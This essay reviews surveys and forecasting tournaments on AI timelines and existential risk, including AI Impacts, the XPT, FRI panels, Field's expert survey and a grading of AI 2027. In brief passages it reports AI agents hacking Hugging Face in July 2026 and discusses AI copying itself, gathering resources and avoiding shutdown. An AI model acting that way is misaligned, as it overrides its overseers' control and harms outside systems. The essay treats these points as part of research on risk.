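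Support for safety research has grown more clearly. The share of respondents who wanted society to give it higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and 72% in 2024. Most of that growth came while the expected date of human-level AI hardly moved, so earlier expected dates can't explain it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a separate survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. People could hold that policy view whether they put the risk at 5% or 50%.

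None of these figures shows individuals changing their minds. Only about 6% of the people who answered in 2022 had also answered in 2016, and in 2023 AI Impacts widened the pool from two publication venues to six. An average can move because new respondents hold different views from earlier ones.

### Who answers

About 15% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2023 took part. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have bothered to open the survey. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines had the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else, which is the best evidence against a large bias.

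That reply weakens the charge that worried people inflated the figure, but it also shows that many respondents put little thought into their answers. On the wording with no deadline, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, so a minority gave very high numbers. Stronger self-selection would probably have produced a much higher median. When people at a public event at Harvard answered almost the same question, their median was in the 40% to 60% range, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

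### The milestones researchers placed too late

The surveys also covered 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the forecasts with what had happened by June 2023. The 2016 group did well, placing six milestones too early and six too late. The 2022 group did much worse, despite having the same questions and six more years of evidence. All nine milestones that machines had reached came sooner than the group expected, and respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so early.

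| Task | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
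| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not by mid-2023 |

When the 2022 survey went out, AI had already reached three of the milestones that respondents expected to take another three to five years. ChatGPT reached another five within about three months, though respondents had expected those to take four to ten years. Their forecasts were too late mostly on language, programming and mathematics, and too early on laundry and some video games.

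Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for a task that seems fairly hard, and give the same number whenever someone asks. In the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later. The 2016 forecasts for the two measures of human-level AI were 77 years apart, which is even stronger evidence that many respondents had no settled view. A researcher who ignores the danger because human-level AI is fifty years off may only mean that it sounds difficult.

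Respondents to the December 2024 survey also underestimated AI progress. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution less than two years after the survey.

### The 2022 tournament

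To get more careful answers than surveys provide, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes four stages, in which participants forecast alone, worked in separate teams of superforecasters or experts, worked in mixed teams, and then read another team's reasoning. Because the Institute could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, it rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say and for writing explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

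The extinction figures below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the figures on AI tests come from its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
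| Average chance given to what AI achieved on four tests | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the groups. The experts' higher figures are also open to doubt, because the reading material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, and people tend to stay near a number they have just seen.

AI won Olympiad gold in July 2025. Both the experts and the superforecasters had thought this very unlikely, but the superforecasters were less accurate, as they were on the other three AI tests. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as hydrogen prices and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between a person's accuracy on these questions and how likely they thought extinction was. So the experts' better record on AI tests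 doesn't show that their 3% estimate of extinction risk is closer to the truth than the superforecasters' 0.38%.

The superforecasters' mistake about the Olympiad gave them only a small reason to raise their estimates of extinction risk. According to Hadshar, the median superforecaster saw a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed, but a 75% chance that he would by 2100. Dividing their 0.38% chance of extinction by 75% gives a rough chance of 0.5% if AGI arrives, so even being certain that AGI would come this century would have raised their estimate only to about 0.5%. They were calm mainly because they expected people to survive AGI, and an Olympiad medal has no bearing on that. Some increase would still be reasonable, because an earlier arrival leaves more of the century for things to go wrong.

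The accuracy report uses the estimates of extinction risk that participants gave in 2022, so it can't show whether the medal changed their estimates. Finding out would take new estimates from the same people after July 2025.

### Eight weeks of argument

In 2023 the Institute asked why the two sides had failed to persuade each other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and had them argue for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

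Both the sceptics and the worried group already expected very capable AI, giving about a 90% chance that it would outperform people in nearly all economically important fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would lead to extinction or some other terrible decline within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. They disagreed mainly about how quickly things could go wrong and how much warning people would get.

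The two groups also looked for an event before 2030 that would bring their views closer together. One of the best they found was an outside evaluator reporting that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown, but they expected even this to close only a small part of the gap. OpenAI's agents went some way towards it when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Since the sceptics had said that a worse event would change their views only a little, there was not much reason to expect this one to settle the argument.

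### Superforecasters catch up on timelines

Since 2025 the Institute has surveyed a larger panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts gave a chance of at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. AI reached this milestone about a year after they made these forecasts.

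In spring 2026, before that result, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the panel's first round about how important AI will be by 2040. The scale ranks credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of those who replied both times, so it is one of the few sources that can show the same people changing their minds.

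| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's importance by 2040, first answer | 7.86 | 7.50 |
| The same question nine months later | 8.06 | 7.89 |
| Median year for AGI, if it arrives by 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 |
| Share expecting AI to be good for the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts. In 2022 they gave later dates than the experts did, and now they give slightly earlier ones. They may still be underestimating the pace of progress, since they expected AI to manage tasks of three and a half hours by the end of 2026, and METR measured a model at just over three hours before the survey closed.

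They have conceded a good deal about AI's abilities and are still the more hopeful group, as one would expect if their calm never depended much on AI being weak. The two answers are consistent, because AI can be good for a country on balance and still carry a few per cent chance of disaster.

### Field's survey of why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field, a researcher on a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, surveyed 111 experts about the reasons for their views. The respondents, two-thirds of whom were academics, rated how far they agreed with nine common opinions taken from interviews with AI researchers.

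| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% |

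The third statement is purely a dependent dismissal, and 42% accepted it more than a year after GPT-4 came out. Famous sceptics such as LeCun and Pinker also give other reasons, so a record of famous people probably understates how many researchers are calm simply because they think AGI is distant. But 77% of respondents said that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, so at least 19% must have agreed with both statements, which suggests that many who accepted the third were not firmly attached to it.

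Field also asked whether people knew certain terms from AI safety. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term usually refers to Bostrom's idea that machines with almost any goal would resist being switched off. Another term was "scalable oversight", which means ways for people to supervise AI more capable than themselves. Among respondents who knew this term fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

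Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments rather than disagreement with them. The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. About ten respondents were AI safety researchers, who knew the terms and were much more worried than the others. They alone could have produced much of the correlation. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety.

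His own experiment also counts against the explanation. Each participant read a short passage, which for some was Stuart Russell's argument for concern, and then rated the statements again. Their views hardly changed. One passage can teach only so much about an unfamiliar subject, but if ignorance were the main obstacle, a clear explanation from a leading scientist should have had some visible effect.

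Experience at work may matter more. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Researchers at universities doubted explosive growth more than those at the leading companies, who had daily experience with the newest systems. But the companies also attract people who expect AI to be powerful, so the interviews can't show how much of the difference comes from that experience.

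### Hinton and the radiologists

People who expect danger or rapid change have also made bad forecasts. In November 2016, years before he became alarmed about AI, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought AI would obviously outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss. Ten years later, hospitals still employ many radiologists.

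Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Being wrong about the timing is one of the most common defences Philip Tetlock heard from experts whose forecasts had failed. Hinton concedes too little with it, because his advice to stop training radiologists depended on the timing. Radiologists also do much more than read images. For example, they choose which scan a patient needs and discuss the result with other doctors.

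In 2016 Hinton expected AI to replace radiologists soon but to take decades to match human intelligence. He later decided that human-level AI would arrive sooner than he had thought. His mistaken forecast about radiologists is a reason to discount his dates, including his warning that a catastrophe might come within ten years, but it has less bearing on his reasons for fear.

The AI Forecast Ledger has settled only five forecasts so far, and four were wrong, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site selects the most publicized predictions, which tend to be the boldest. Todd graded a wider set and found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

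People worried about AI's risks have underestimated the pace of its progress at least as often. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated that AI able to do everything people do would arrive around 2052, and two years later she moved the date to 2040. Todd has spent years urging people to work on AI safety, yet he gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem like Navier–Stokes by the end of 2027.

### The dates in *AI 2027*

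*AI 2027* is easier to check than most warnings because it describes events month by month. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI over safety concerns. The scenario's dates were close to his median forecast when the team began writing, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%.

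Some forecasts in AI 2027 were too fast. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on a standard programming test by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast. The forecasters also reported an error in a graph they had published with the scenario. The length of programming tasks that AI could complete was growing on schedule when measured against the corrected curve.

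In the scenario, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that speed, the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expected them somewhat later than that because growth in computing power is likely to slow. Both changed their own forecasts to match. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of programming was late 2029. After a few months of faster progress, he moved it to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and he moved it slightly earlier in a later update.

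The forecasters publicly revised their dates in both directions before 2027, the year in their title, had begun. A weakness of this method is that a forecast revised every quarter can stay a few years ahead indefinitely. It is fair to judge the forecasters on their original dates as well as their latest ones, and events in 2027 will show whether the original dates were right.

Kokotajlo's estimate of the danger has not fallen with the delays. In 2024 he put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%, and Alexander now reports Kokotajlo's figure for AI killing everyone as about 80%. A delay of a year or two gave him little reason to lower his estimate. The researchers in AI Impacts' surveys likewise had little reason to raise theirs when the dates moved earlier.
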